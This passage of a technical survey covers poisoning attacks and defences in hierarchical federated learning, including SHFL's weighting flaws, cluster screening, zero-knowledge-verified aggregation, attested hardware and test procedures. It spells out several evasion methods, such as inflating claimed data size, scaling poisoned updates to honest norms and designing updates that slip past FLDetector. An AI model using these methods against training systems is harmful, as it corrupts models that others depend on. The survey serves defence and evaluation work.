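Doubling the distance cuts a group's share from 10% to 1%, whereas weights proportional to $x$ would have cut it to about 5%. The "−1" in the formula makes the penalty this steep, and the penalty applies equally to an honest group with unusual data, such as a base station that serves a hospital when the others serve schools. The penalty can also reinforce itself, because a global model that has learned almost nothing from the hospital will fit its data badly in the next round, and the hospital's clients will again have to move the model a long way.

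The top row of the table is more worrying because a group that returns the global model almost unchanged gets 91% of the total weight, and training nearly stops. Tavallaie and colleagues do not discuss this case. An attacker who only wants to keep the model from improving would need to keep one group's result very close to the old model. The edge filter would help the attacker do this, since it ranks clients who hardly change the model as the most reliable. Limiting the ratio of distances in $x_i$ would prevent this.

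Reported data size is another weakness, because it is a multiplier in $x_i$. A group that is twice as far away regains its full weight of 1 if it claims twice as much data. In the experiments on handwritten digits, each group's three chosen clients held about 1,800 images in total. If one client claimed enough images to raise that total to 18,000, its group would contribute 61% of the global model even at twice the normal distance, and that client would account for 57% of the model.

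The floor lets an honest group keep a little influence, but it also needs some care because 1% of an enormous update is still large. If the other groups send 1 for some parameter and the malicious one sends 1,000, a 1% share moves the result from 1 to about 11.

### What SHFL's experiments show

The simulation had 100 clients under ten aggregators, with three clients per group taking part in each of 100 rounds. In the non-IID runs, every client had images of a single class. The main attack was projected gradient ascent, in which a malicious client trains to increase the model's error and then adjusts the length of its update. Five or ten randomly chosen clients used it. The table gives each method's highest accuracy, in per cent, with ten attackers.

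| Method | Digits, IID | Digits, non-IID | Clothing, non-IID | CIFAR-10, IID | CIFAR-10, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average, no attack | 99 | 92 | 76 | 52 | 50 |
| Plain average | 95 | 11 | 10 | 25 | 11 |
| Trimmed mean | 94 | 10 | 10 | 26 | 10 |
| Multi-Krum | 97 | 38 | 29 | 29 | 31 |
| SHFL | 98 | 76 | 70 | 56 | 49 |

SHFL's lead on non-IID data is far too large to be due to chance. Without attackers, its accuracy at the end of training, after 80 rounds on digits, was between 0.1 points below and 1.3 points above that of plain averaging, although one network had been 12 points behind after 20 rounds.

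It is harder to tell how much of SHFL's lead comes from its rules, because the competing methods ran without a hierarchy, with all 100 clients connected to the top server. Tavallaie and colleagues also used Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean to choose clients and then averaged those clients' models, although the trimmed mean normally filters parameters rather than clients. A fairer test would have run Multi-Krum at each of the ten aggregators.

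Maximum accuracy is also a strange measure for an attack that can destroy a model in the middle of training. Multi-Krum's maximum on IID digits is 97% even in the run with five attackers, where its accuracy fell from 97.61% to 14.14% at round 26 and the model did not recover. Here the measure overstates how well SHFL's competitors performed. In the non-IID runs it may do the same for SHFL, whose accuracy on digits dropped several times with ten attackers before recovering to above 60%.

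Several competing models failed because the poisoned values grew until calculations produced invalid numbers. An aggregator that rejected non-finite entries and clipped updates with large norms would have prevented at least that kind of failure, so the paper's most obvious missing comparison is plain averaging with clipping.

The attack was also easier for SHFL to detect than the original version. The original scales the poisoned update to the average length of honest updates, so a length filter cannot catch it. Tavallaie and colleagues argue that an attacker under one aggregator cannot see other clients' models, so they scaled the update by the length of the whole global model instead. But a malicious client can train honestly once on its own data, measure the length of the resulting update, and scale its poisoned update to match.

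The paper includes a log of the top server's weights over three rounds in which two groups each had an attacker taking part:

| Round | Two attacked groups | Eight other groups | Attacked groups' share of the global model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.70 and 1.72 | 0.81–0.85 | 34% |
| 1 | 1.42 and 1.51 | 0.81–1.02 | 29% |
| 2 | 0.10 and 0.10 | 1.10–1.53 | 2% |

Tavallaie and colleagues point to the third of these rounds, when the server cut both groups to the minimum weight. The attack was already under way in the two rounds before it, but weighting by closeness to the global model gave these groups more weight than any other group, and more than the 20% they would have had under equal weights. If all groups had the same amount of data, the weights in round 0 imply that the attacked models were about a third closer to the global model than the honest ones.

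SHFL had less of an advantage against label flipping by 30 or 40 malicious clients. On IID CIFAR-10 images it reached 41% and 46%, while plain averaging reached 49% and 48%. Tavallaie and colleagues explain that removing suspected clients also removes honest ones, which can do more harm than a weak attack. On the clothing images, the paper reports 97% for SHFL under attack, nine points more than plain averaging reached with no attack. SHFL's four results on clothing images are almost identical to its four on handwritten digits, so a copying error seems likely.

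Under gradient ascent on non-IID data, accuracy was often higher with ten attackers than with five. For SHFL, it was seven or eight points higher in three of the four tests. Single runs evidently vary by at least that much, so only the large gaps in these tables are meaningful.

### Sending several models from one group

An aggregator can sort its group's updates into clusters and send up an average for each, rather than a single result for the whole group. *SHIELD* (Siriwardhana, Porambage and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea for hierarchical systems. The edge server clusters its clients' updates, filters out outliers and averages each cluster. The top server then selects the best cluster and builds the global model from it.

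An invented example shows what the extra information is worth. Three aggregators serve ten clients each, and every aggregator finds two clusters:

| Aggregator | Larger or first cluster | Other cluster | Single average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 2), 7 clients | (−1, 6), 3 clients | (1.8, 3.2) |
| 2 | (3, 2), 7 clients | (−8, −8), 3 clients | (−0.3, −1) |
| 3 | (2, 3), 5 clients | (−1, 5), 5 clients | (0.5, 4) |

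If the top server received only one average from each aggregator, it could leave out aggregator 2's result, but it would lose the updates of seven honest clients along with those of three attackers. With the cluster averages, it can drop (−8, −8) alone. It can also see, as no single aggregator could, that the unusual cluster under aggregator 1 closely matches one under aggregator 3, which makes rare but honest data a more plausible explanation.

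The benefit depends on how the top server uses the clusters. If it keeps only the cluster type that looks best, it discards the eight honest clients near (−1, 6). Attackers with accomplices under every aggregator could make a malicious cluster recur too. Each additional cluster also requires uploading another full model, which offsets some of the traffic savings the hierarchy was meant to provide.

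Choosing a cluster automatically is also difficult. *SRFed* (2026), a method for a single server, divides clients into $K$ clusters with k-means and measures how closely the updates in each cluster align in direction with the cluster's centre. It keeps the $K-1$ most uniform clusters and excludes the remaining one as potentially malicious. Like two-cluster k-means, it therefore excludes some clients in every round, even without an attack. It would also keep attackers who send nearly identical updates and drop honest clients with varied data. An attacker alone in a cluster would pass too, because its update is the cluster's centre.

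Siriwardhana and colleagues report that SHIELD defended hierarchical systems on several datasets, under different attacks and data distributions, with negligible loss of normal performance. *Robust Aggregation Technique Against Poisoning Attacks in Multi-Stage Federated Learning Applications* (Siriwardhana, Porambage and colleagues, 2024) tested an earlier, three-layer version on an augmented-reality task, where it withstood attackers in various positions. Siriwardhana's doctoral thesis at the University of Oulu, *Robust federated learning for resilient distributed networking*, extended the defence to trees with more layers.

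Robust rules designed for one server and its clients can work in a hierarchy. FoggyTrust, for example, runs such a rule unchanged at each aggregator and did better than the single-server original under the strongest attacks on CIFAR-10. The SHIELD paper justifies a new method by arguing that these rules are ineffective in a hierarchy, which is too sweeping. The argument is more convincing for the top server, which receives only a handful of inputs, each a mixture of client updates.

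Cluster averages are also useful if the operators do not want a single global model. *Flight* (2024) notes that an intermediate aggregator's model is more regional because it depends on the data of the clients below it. If the top-level aggregator keeps reducing the weight of a region's honest clients, that region might do better keeping its own model, at least for local use.

### Counts and scores to send along

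The top server can compute a weighted average from each group's model and number of examples. To judge whether a group's result is suspicious, it also needs the number of clients that contributed and a measure of how much their updates varied.

Suppose a group's average for some parameter is 1.5 above that of the other groups, and individual clients in the group vary with a standard deviation of 2. If four clients contributed, the average has a standard deviation of 2/√4 = 1, and a difference of 1.5 is unremarkable. If 25 contributed, the standard deviation is 2/√25 = 0.4, and the same difference is almost four standard deviations. The top server can't distinguish these cases without the number of clients.

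Computing the spread takes little work if the aggregator can read the updates. Under secure aggregation, clients can submit the squares of their entries along with the entries, and the aggregator can calculate the variance from the two totals. This doubles the upload, and a malicious client can falsify its squares.

It also helps to report how many clients each aggregator drops. An aggregator that normally drops one client in ten and suddenly drops six in ten may be under attack, or its threshold may no longer suit its clients' data after a change in that data. Sharing reputation scores is more delicate because it requires an identity that the top server or the neighbouring aggregators can follow. But it helps when phones move between base stations, since an attacker would otherwise start afresh under each new aggregator.

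Strict screening can undo the privacy that the hierarchy provides. An aggregator that uses Krum, for example, sends a single client's update to the top server as the group's result. The same happens if a filter leaves only one update or a cluster has only one client. The aggregator should require a minimum number of contributors before it sends a result, as Google's 2019 design did for its secure-aggregation groups. It should merge clusters that are too small or withhold their results.

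### What current frameworks let an intermediate node run

An operator can use these methods only if the software allows custom code at the right level of the tree. NVIDIA's *Hierarchical FLARE* documentation describes a suitable structure. (This FLARE is a software framework, unrelated to the detection method.) Each client-side node of the tree runs a separate process for each job. The lowest processes aggregate the results from their edge devices and send them to their parents, which aggregate what they receive and pass it up until the server's process produces the final result. Any rule that evaluates individual clients therefore has to run in the lowest processes.

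Globus Labs' *Flight* also supports trees with several aggregators. Its developers built it partly because most frameworks allow only one aggregator above a flat layer of devices.

Flower, another widely used framework, has that flatter layout in its basic architecture. One long-running hub, the SuperLink, connects to many SuperNodes, which run the client side of the training. Users write a server program and a client program, which communicate only through the SuperLink and SuperNodes. Code that screens individual updates would go in the server program. To add an intermediate aggregator, a team would probably have to write a client program that collects updates from the devices below it, screens and combines them, and returns the result as though it came from one client, along with the number of examples behind the surviving updates.

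## Checking that the intermediate aggregator did its job

All the defences so far assume that the aggregator screens, combines and reports honestly. Moving detection from the top server to the aggregators therefore means trusting machines that the top server's operators may not control. With ten equal groups, each aggregator supplies a tenth of the global model, so an intruder who takes over one has as much influence as ten malicious clients. The intruder may also be able to read every honest update in the group, and could then calculate exactly the mean and spread that attackers using "A Little Is Enough" otherwise have to estimate.

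*PRoVeFL* (2026) describes a malicious server that can inject its own updates, leave out some clients' contributions, and alter the result. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* adds tampering with the scores and thresholds that decide which clients to exclude. A software fault could cause the same damage, for example by switching off the filter. The table shows what the top server could detect if it received only each group's result and reported client count.

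| Fault | What the top server could detect |
|---|---|
| The aggregator skips the screening | Nothing, unless an attack makes the group's result unusual |
| It drops honest clients | A low count, if the aggregator reports the count truthfully |
| It replaces the result | A result far from those of the other groups, but not a small shift |
| It inflates the count | A count larger than the group's known size |
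| It reads or copies private updates | Nothing |

The top server might catch a crude replacement, such as the reversed signs in Alqattan's tests of malicious edge servers. It is much less likely to catch an aggregator that chooses among genuine updates. *DIST-FL* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained an image classifier with 100 clients, 30 of which had pictures of trucks. When the server excluded 25 of those 30, the model became poor at recognising trucks, although every update in the average was genuine.

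### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, published in September 2026, makes the aggregator use two cryptographic tools to prove that it screened and averaged the updates correctly.

A commitment fixes a value without revealing it. The protocol uses Pedersen commitments, in which a client with value $m$ picks a random number $o$ and publishes

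$$c = mG + oH$$

where $G$ and $H$ are public. Here is a small example with $G=3$, $H=10$ and arithmetic modulo 101:

| | Value | Random number | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client 1 | 5 | 7 | 85 |
| Client 2 | 8 | 4 | 64 |
| Sum | 13 | 11 | 149, that is 48 |

The commitment 85 does not reveal client 1's value, because a value of 6 with the random number 37 would also give 85. With numbers this small, client 1 could work out the 37 and later claim that its value was 6. Real systems prevent this by making $G$ and $H$ points on an elliptic curve, where finding a second value and random number that give the same commitment is computationally infeasible. These commitments suit federated learning because anyone can add them up to get a valid commitment to the sum of the hidden values, as the last row shows.

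A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that hidden values satisfy a stated relation without revealing anything else about them. For example, an aggregator can prove that a hidden score is above a threshold. In one standard method, it commits to the binary digits of the score minus the threshold, then proves that each digit is 0 or 1 and that together they make up the difference. A negative difference has no such digits, so the proof would fail.

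### One round of the protocol

1. Each client scales its update to length 1. It publishes a commitment to every parameter and another to the update's original length, and signs them together with the round number so that nobody can reuse them. The commitments go on a bulletin board, a public record that allows additions but no changes. The client sends the values and random numbers behind them to the aggregator.
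2. The aggregator adds up all the scaled updates to get a reference direction and computes each update's cosine similarity to it. A first proof shows that the calculations behind these scores match the published commitments.
3. The aggregator compares each score with a public threshold. It commits to a 1 for every client it keeps and a 0 for every client it excludes, and a second proof shows that each hidden digit is correct.
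4. The aggregator restores the original lengths, multiplies each update by its hidden digit and averages the updates it kept. A third proof covers the sum and the division. The aggregator then reveals the average, but not which clients it excluded or how many.
5. The verifier, who can be a client or an outside auditor, collects all the signed commitments posted before the deadline and checks the proofs against the full set. If the aggregator left out, replaced or added an update, the check fails.

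Hiding the exclusions also makes it harder for attackers to learn how close they can get to the threshold.

The rule is simple because each operation adds to the proof. Medians need sorting and Krum needs pairwise distances, both of which are expensive to prove. The protocol even avoids the square root and division in cosine similarity. With $r$ as the reference, $u_i$ as a scaled update and $t$ as the threshold, the aggregator proves that

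$$(r \cdot u_i)^2 \ge t^2 \lVert r \rVert^2 \quad\text{and}\quad r \cdot u_i \ge 0$$

Without the second condition, an update in exactly the wrong direction would pass, because squaring removes the minus sign.

### A valid proof of a bad decision

The proof shows that the aggregator followed the rule, but the rule may still miss an attack. For the ten clients in the screening examples, with the threshold of 0.903 used in the paper's timing tests, the filter makes the same mistakes as Multi-Krum. It excludes the honest client H along with the attacker I and keeps the attacker J, and the aggregator can still produce a valid proof for this result.

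The protocol's optional similarity weights rise more steeply than the cosine itself. They would raise J's share of the average from 12.5% to about 18%, because J's direction is closer to the reference than most honest clients' directions are.

A bigger gap is that the test checks only an update's direction, and the protocol then restores its original length. If J sent (1,000, 1,000) instead of (1, 1), its score would be the same, but the group's average would jump from (2.75, 1.88) to about (128, 127). An operator should add a limit on the committed length, which would take roughly one more comparison proof per client.

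The reference is the sum of the clients' updates, whereas FLTrust's reference comes from trusted data. The method therefore depends on honest clients, and the paper assumes that at most half of the clients are malicious.

### Accuracy and cost

The accuracy tests used three datasets (handwritten characters, tweets and artificial data), with 20 or more clients, 10–40% of them malicious. Averaged over six attacks, the model's accuracy with the provable rule was 2.7 percentage points below that of plain averaging without an attack. The drop was 2.8 points with the median and 4.1 with Krum. It was 1.8 points with FLAegis, an earlier filter by some of the same researchers that is impractical to prove, so making the rule provable lowered accuracy by about one point. With SafeFL, which did well in the tests by Dou and colleagues, the drop was 21.9 points.

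On the handwritten characters, the filter classified every client correctly under five of the six attacks. Under the sixth, Min-Sum, it classified about 91% correctly when 10% of clients were malicious, which is hardly better than the 90% it would score by flagging nobody. When 40% of clients were malicious, it classified about 81% correctly. The tests did not include backdoors.

The paper reports that the prototype created and checked proofs within minutes and that they took up hundreds of megabytes. The first and third proofs grow with the number of parameters multiplied by the number of clients, while the threshold proof grows mainly with the number of clients. For larger systems, the paper gives estimates from a cost calculator, assuming a large cloud server:

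| Parameters | Clients | Time to create the proofs | Time to check them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | 1.8 minutes | 9 seconds |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 2.5 minutes | 1.4 minutes |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 6 minutes | 1.4 minutes |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 30 minutes | 14 minutes |

These figures are rough. Ten times as many parameters and ten times as many clients should mean about 100 times as much work. The checking times rise by about that much, but the estimated time to create the proofs rises only 17-fold.

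Clients also upload more. A commitment takes about 32 bytes, compared with four for an ordinary parameter, so a client with a million parameters uploads 32 MB of commitments for a 4 MB update. This might be acceptable for a few hospitals that train on scans, the paper's example, but hardly for phones.

The basic version also relies on the aggregator to check that clients scaled their updates correctly. An aggregator working with a malicious client could accept an oversized update, which would distort the scores. In a stricter version, each client must prove the length of its own update. For a million parameters, this adds an estimated 2.6 minutes of computing per client, and 28 minutes of checking when there are 1,000 clients.

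### Verifying updates the aggregator cannot read

The protocol hides the updates from the public, but the aggregator still receives them in full. *Verifiability and Privacy in Federated Learning through Context-Hiding Multi-Key Homomorphic Authenticators* (Bottoni, 2025) combines secure aggregation with tags that let clients check the aggregate without seeing one another's updates. This works for models with millions of parameters, but it proves only that the aggregator combined the updates correctly and does not detect poisoned updates.

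*Verifiable Secure Aggregation via Dual Servers with Linear Tags in Federated Learning* (2026) splits the updates between two servers, as DP2Guard does, and has each server check the other's work. It also assumes that the servers do not collude. *PRoVeFL* aims to combine privacy, screening and verification, and notes that adding verification to fully encrypted aggregation often requires resource-intensive proofs.

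### What a tree would need

The September protocol has one aggregator, and the paper leaves systems with several to future work. Much of the protocol should carry over, because commitments can be added across groups. Each intermediate aggregator could publish commitments to the sum of the updates it kept and to their number. Anyone could add these together, and the top server would divide once and prove that division. If the top server also screened the groups' results, it would need further proofs for those decisions.

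The signatures would have to be valid across the whole tree. The protocol allows each client one submission per round, but if every aggregator kept its own list, a client that can reach two edge servers could submit to both. Each group would also need an honest majority, as with other rules that depend on one.

Access to the bulletin board is harder to arrange. If clients reach the internet through the edge server, a dishonest server can block a client's commitments before they reach the board and still produce a valid proof for the remaining clients. Clients would need another route to the board, or at least a way to check later that their commitments arrived and to complain if they did not.

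A hierarchy would speed up creating the proofs but not checking them. By the estimates above, ten aggregators with 100 clients each could create their proofs in parallel in 2.5 minutes, while one aggregator with 1,000 clients would take 30 minutes. But a top server checking all ten proofs in turn would still need about 14 minutes. If the aggregators average several times before each global round, each group average needs its own proof.

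### Agreement among edge servers

Another way to check an aggregator is to have other servers repeat its work. *Trustworthy Federated Learning via Blockchain* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) describes a system in which the edge servers take turns as the primary server. All clients send their signed models to the primary, which combines them with Multi-Krum and sends the result and all the clients' models to the other servers. These servers repeat the calculation, exchange votes, and accept the result if enough of them agree. If the primary computed it wrongly, they reject it and choose another primary.

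Servers can check the aggregator's result by voting only if fewer than a third of them are malicious. Suppose that $f$ of $M$ servers are malicious. They may never answer, so the others cannot wait for more than $M-f$ votes. But the missing votes may belong to slow honest servers, in which case all $f$ malicious servers are among the voters. The $M-2f$ honest votes must outnumber the $f$ malicious ones, so $M$ must be greater than $3f$. A committee of four can therefore tolerate one malicious member. *Trustless Federated Learning at Edge-Scale* (2025) uses a committee of seven, which tolerates two, and recommends 20–100 members for real systems.

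Yang and colleagues simulated four edge servers and ten clients. When four clients sent random parameters, the system recognised handwritten digits with 97.9% accuracy, compared with 86.4% for plain averaging on a single server. The simulation had no malicious servers, so this result is evidence for Multi-Krum but not for the voting. The claim that the system withstands malicious servers is based on the known properties of the voting protocol.

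Repeating the aggregation on other servers cancels much of the communication a hierarchy saves. With ten clients and four servers, the primary sends 11 models to each of the other three servers. Those 33 transfers come on top of the ten uploads, while an ordinary hierarchy of the same size would need ten uploads and four group results. A single curious server can also read every client's model. The other servers can check only the updates the primary passes on, and Wu and colleagues point out that these servers cannot tell whether a missing update never reached the primary or the primary suppressed it.

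### Attested hardware

An aggregator can run its screening program in a trusted execution environment, where its operator can't tamper with it. The top server checks the program by remote attestation. The processor issues a report containing a hash of the running code, a short value that changes if the code does. As *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025) explains, the processor signs this report with a key that the hardware's manufacturer endorses. The top server then compares the hash with that of the approved program. Like a zero-knowledge proof, a valid report shows which rule the aggregator ran, but not how well that rule detects malicious updates.

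Attestation adds much less overhead than the proofs. Lei, Abid and colleagues (2026), in *Private Computation Space*, ran a system for farms with an attested aggregator in the cloud. It monitored soil nitrogen at three sites in New York for six months and predicted water loss at ten Californian weather stations for ten months. The protected hardware added less than 2% to the total training time. Lei and colleagues assume that farmers would not poison a model they use themselves, and they exclude physical attacks on the hardware. Their deployment shows that attested aggregation is practical, but it did not test any defence against poisoning.

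The operator of the host machine still controls which data reach the protected program and can restart it from an earlier saved state. Wu and colleagues show that an attacker can use this to expose a client's private update by running the aggregation with all the clients, restarting the program and repeating the aggregation without that client, and subtracting the second total from the first. A curious server could do much the same after SHARE's regrouping.

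Krum makes the attack even easier because its result is a single client's update. The attacker withholds the encrypted updates one at a time until the result changes, which identifies the client whose update Krum had chosen. The attacker can then remove that client and repeat the process to reveal another update. The approved program runs correctly throughout, so attestation does not detect the attack.

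DIST-FL has several attested servers keep a shared record that nobody can roll back. Before aggregating, the leading server must receive reports from at least $f+1$ servers on which updates arrived, where $f$ is the maximum number of servers that may be dishonest. At least one of the reporting servers is then honest and can report a client that the leader left out. In tests on 50 cloud machines in three data centres, with up to 3,400 clients, the system performed about as well as a single attested server. Putting the additional servers at every base station would still be expensive.

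*LATTEO* (2025) arranges attestation in two layers, which would suit hierarchical aggregation. The service provider attests one coordinating program, which then attests the aggregation programs on other servers, even if their processors come from different manufacturers.

### SHeRAA-FL: choosing the aggregator by score

*Mitigating adversarial attacks in federated learning based network traffic classification applications* (Ariffin et al., 2025) presents SHeRAA-FL, a system that uses attestation to choose which client acts as the aggregator. The system trains models to classify network traffic and groups clients by organisation. Each client stores keys and hashes in a trusted platform module, a security chip common in ordinary computers. Unlike a trusted execution environment, this chip does not protect the program while it runs.

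Before training, the top server scores every client. A client earns 15 points if its training program is unmodified, and more for having few running processes or open ports, data without a suspected backdoor pattern, and a test model that performs well. The highest-scoring client in each organisation becomes its aggregator. A client whose program has changed must either leave or give its data to that aggregator, and sharing the data gives up the privacy that federated learning is meant to provide.

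The tests used six clients and a simulated security chip. When four of the six clients flipped labels, accuracy fell from 91.3% to 86.4% with this method and to below 1% with Krum and Multi-Krum. When four clients planted a backdoor, the attack failed in all five attempts against this method but succeeded in two to four out of five against the others. Training took 25–28% longer.

The data checks contributed more to these results than attestation did. Flipping labels does not change the training program or its hash, so only the test model can detect the bad data. The backdoor was also easy to find because each attacker copied one pattern across all 740 input features of 20,000 examples, and the system looks for repeated rows.

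No test included a malicious aggregator; the attackers were always ordinary clients. An aggregator proves its identity to the top server with a secret token, but the token does not show how the aggregator calculated the group's result. If an intruder took over the top-scoring client after the initial check, the top server would accept whatever that client sent.

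## Testing the arrangement before relying on it

An operator has to attack a copy of the system and count the screening rule's mistakes to find out whether the rule works on its own clients, because neither proofs nor attestation can show this.

### A test procedure

The copy should have the planned tree, the planned number of clients per aggregator, and data divided as unevenly as in the real network.

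1. Set a limit for every measurement before the first run.
2. Train without attackers, once with plain averaging and once with the defence. The difference in accuracy is what the defence costs.
3. Attack the system under plain averaging. If the attack does no harm, use a stronger one.
4. Run the same attack against the defence.
5. Stop the attack and continue training, to see whether the damage fades.
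6. Repeat steps 2–5 from several random starting points and under different conditions.
7. Run the defence on the real clients for a trial period in which it records flags but excludes nobody.

The operator should reject the deployment if it exceeds a limit under any realistic condition, because an average over all conditions could hide a failure in one of them.

Step 3 matters because some tasks are hard to poison. In *Decoding FL Defenses*, Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) attacked the trimmed mean when 20% of clients were malicious. Accuracy fell by less than one point on handwritten digits and by as much as 50 points on CIFAR-10. Of the 50 defence papers they reviewed, about 30% tested only on handwritten digits.

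The limit on false alarms depends on how much a false alarm harms the client. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) lists exclusion from later tasks, a damaged reputation and lost payments, and recommends that developers weigh these against the harm an undetected attacker could do.

### What to record

| Measurement | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | Share of ordinary test inputs the model gets right after training without attackers |
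| Accuracy under attack | The same share after training with attackers |
| Backdoor success | Share of inputs with the trigger that get the attacker's answer, leaving out inputs for which that answer is correct |
| Missed detections | Share of malicious updates that the defence lets through |
| False alarms | Share of honest updates that the defence flags |

Accuracy alone is not enough to identify malicious edge nodes. In a hierarchical test on movement data, *Information-Theoretically Secure Aggregation for Lightweight Federated Learning* (2026) reports 91.6% accuracy when all ten edge nodes were honest, 93.6% when one reversed the signs of its results, and 90.1% when three did.

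Detection rates can also be a misleading measure of whether a backdoor works. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports a backdoor attack that succeeded on every trigger image even though Multi-Krum caught 82% of the malicious updates. *SoK* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, 2026) reports tests on CIFAR-10 in which FLTrust admitted 64% of malicious updates, but the backdoor worked on only 21% of trigger images.

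The operator should also measure backdoor success before any poisoning starts. Dao and colleagues tested an attack called IBA, which trains a separate network to design its triggers. These triggers worked in up to 60% of cases on a model that nobody had poisoned yet. Screening updates cannot prevent that part of the attack's success.

The test needs all five measurements for each aggregator as well as overall. A false-alarm rate of 5% across ten equal groups could mean 5% in every group, or 50% in one and none in the rest. Accuracy needs a breakdown by client and by class. When Khan and colleagues gave one class of photographs ten times as many examples as each of the others, overall accuracy under attack was 48%, but average accuracy across the classes was 27%. Only 4% of the papers they reviewed gave results for individual clients.

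Test results also depend on whether measurement continues after the attack stops. Dao and colleagues compared plain averaging with the median under a backdoor attack with a fixed trigger. Near the end of the attack, the backdoor succeeded 58% of the time under plain averaging and 60% under the median. After the attack stopped, success stayed above 50% for 263 rounds under plain averaging and for six rounds under the median. Twelve of the 19 attack studies that Lian and colleagues reviewed had no attack-free period at the end, so they could not have found such a difference.

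The test record should include the best and final values of each measurement, and preferably the whole curve. It should also report each run separately, because a backdoor that succeeds completely in two runs and fails in three has an average success rate of 40%, which is not the result of any single run.

### When attackers are rare

Suppose five of 100 clients are malicious, and in each round a detector flags, on average, 90% of malicious clients and 5% of honest ones. It then flags an average of 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 malicious clients and 95 × 0.05 = 4.75 honest ones per round, so more than half of its flags are wrong. The next table shows the results for the same detector with other numbers of malicious clients.

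| Malicious clients among 100 | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 4.95 | 15% |
| 5 | 4.5 | 4.75 | 49% |
| 20 | 18 | 4 | 82% |

Many published tests make 20% of clients malicious, which makes flags look far more reliable than they would be in a network with few attackers. At an aggregator with ten honest clients and no attackers, this detector would flag at least one client in 40% of rounds.

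*FedSecurity* (2023) notes that attacks are infrequent in practice and recommends activating a defence only after detecting one. Suppose the five attackers are active in one round out of ten. Over ten rounds, the detector flags 4.5 malicious updates and about 50 honest ones, so 8% of its flags are correct. If the system first tests each round as a whole, with the same 90% detection and 5% false-positive rates, and runs the detector only when that test finds an attack, about 38% of the flags are correct.

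Repeated rounds help much more, provided the errors are independent. The operator could exclude only clients flagged in at least three of five rounds. This rule would exclude an attacker with a probability of 99.1% and an honest client with a probability of 0.12%.

| How false alarms fall on honest clients | Rule | Attackers excluded | Honest clients excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | Exclude at the first flag in five rounds | 5.0 | 21.5 |
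| Independently | Exclude after three flags in five rounds | 4.96 | 0.11 |
| Mostly on the same five clients | Exclude after three flags in five rounds | 4.96 | 4.96 |

In the last row, five honest clients with unusual data are flagged in 90% of rounds, while the other 90 honest clients are almost never flagged. The average false-alarm rate is still 5%, but repeated flags against a client are no more reliable than a single flag.

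Non-IID data cause the rule to flag the same honest clients repeatedly, because a client with unusual data usually has the same unusual data in every round. The operator can detect this problem by counting flags for each client in a trial without attackers. With a 5% false-positive rate and independent errors, each client would get about five flags over 100 rounds, and 15 would be very unusual. If a client gets 90, the rule cannot reliably distinguish its normal updates from malicious ones.

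For the same reason, running more rounds does not make up for testing too few clients. If a test with 95 honest clients produces no false alarms, the rule could still regularly flag as many as 3% of all honest clients.

### Conditions to vary

| Condition | Settings to compare | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Placement of attackers | Spread over all aggregators; gathered at one | Gathered attackers can outnumber the honest clients in a group |
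| Data | Equal; unequal in amount and in classes | Varied honest updates cause false alarms and give attackers room to hide |
| Group size | Half the planned size; planned; double | Small groups lose their honest majority more often, while large masked groups are more often contaminated |
| Levels | One layer of aggregators; two | Each extra average hides more of the evidence |
| Attackers' knowledge | None; full knowledge of the rule | An informed attacker can avoid the filter |

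Testing every combination would take 48 set-ups, or 240 runs if each set-up is run from five starting points. Testers can do fewer runs by beginning with the planned deployment, changing one condition at a time, and then combining the most damaging settings.

How a tester divides the data among clients can decide the result. Khan and colleagues compared two common methods on clothing images. One gives clients equal amounts of data, with some images of every class, and produces groups of clients with similar data. The other varies the amounts and leaves many clients without some classes. With the most uneven settings and no attack, the trimmed mean reached 84% accuracy under the first method and 86% under the second. Under attack, it reached 75% under the first and 59% under the second. FoggyTrust's main tests used a division like the first. Raj P V and colleagues report that most studies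 use only one non-IID setting.

The nominal number of attackers is also a poor guide to how many take part in a given round. If ten of 100 clients are malicious and the server picks ten clients at random per round, about a third of rounds contain no attacker. A tester should record how many attackers take part in every round and at every aggregator.

Comparisons between trees should keep the amount of local training equal, which Alqattan and colleagues did not do. Every defence should also run in the same tree, which was not done when SHFL was compared with its competitors. Attackers under different aggregators could each plant part of a trigger, so that the parts combine only at the top server. This attack remains untested, and Lian and colleagues list it as an open problem.

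### Attackers who know the rule

Testing a filter with an attack designed for another defence overestimates the filter's protection, sometimes badly. The test measures how far that attack happens to fall from the boundary between updates the filter accepts and those it rejects, whereas an attacker who knows the filter will choose the most damaging update that it accepts.

FLDetector predicts each client's next update from its earlier ones and flags clients that depart from the prediction. Khan and colleagues found that it made no mistakes on handwritten digits against an attack that wasn't designed to evade it. They then designed an attack whose updates stay close to the predictions. Against this attack, when clients sent single gradients, FLDetector missed 80–100% of the attackers and flagged 39–48% of the honest clients, so acting on its flags would have removed much of the honest data.

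About 40% of the defence papers in one review used only simple attacks, such as random noise or reversed signs. Krauß and Dmitrienko (2023) found in *Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations* that papers define "adaptive attacker" differently, so even a paper that claims to test one needs a closer look. A tester should write down whether the attacker knows the defence's rule, its threshold, the other clients' updates and any reference dataset.

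A real attacker under one aggregator may not see other clients' updates, but can read a published detection rule and learn its threshold by trial and error. It seems reasonable to assume in every acceptance test that the attacker knows the rule, and to test separately the harder case where the attacker also knows honest clients' updates.

### What ByzFL and BackFed measure

Two frameworks from 2025 provide ready-made attacks and defences. ByzFL, by González and colleagues, focuses on accuracy under attack. It runs every attack the tester chooses for each number of malicious clients and each degree of data variation. It records the highest accuracy the model reached under each attack and reports the lowest of these values.

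It is sensible to judge a defence by its result against the worst attack because results vary widely between attacks. With ten honest clients, two malicious ones and very uneven data, the trimmed mean did well against an optimised version of "A Little Is Enough" but poorly against two other attacks. ByzFL's optimised attacks use the honest updates and search for the strength that shifts the aggregator's result furthest, so they test the defence against an informed attacker.

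Reporting only the highest accuracy reached during training hides a late collapse, as it did in SHFL's comparison, so a tester should read the accuracy curves, which ByzFL also plots. The attacks described in the ByzFL paper do not include backdoors.

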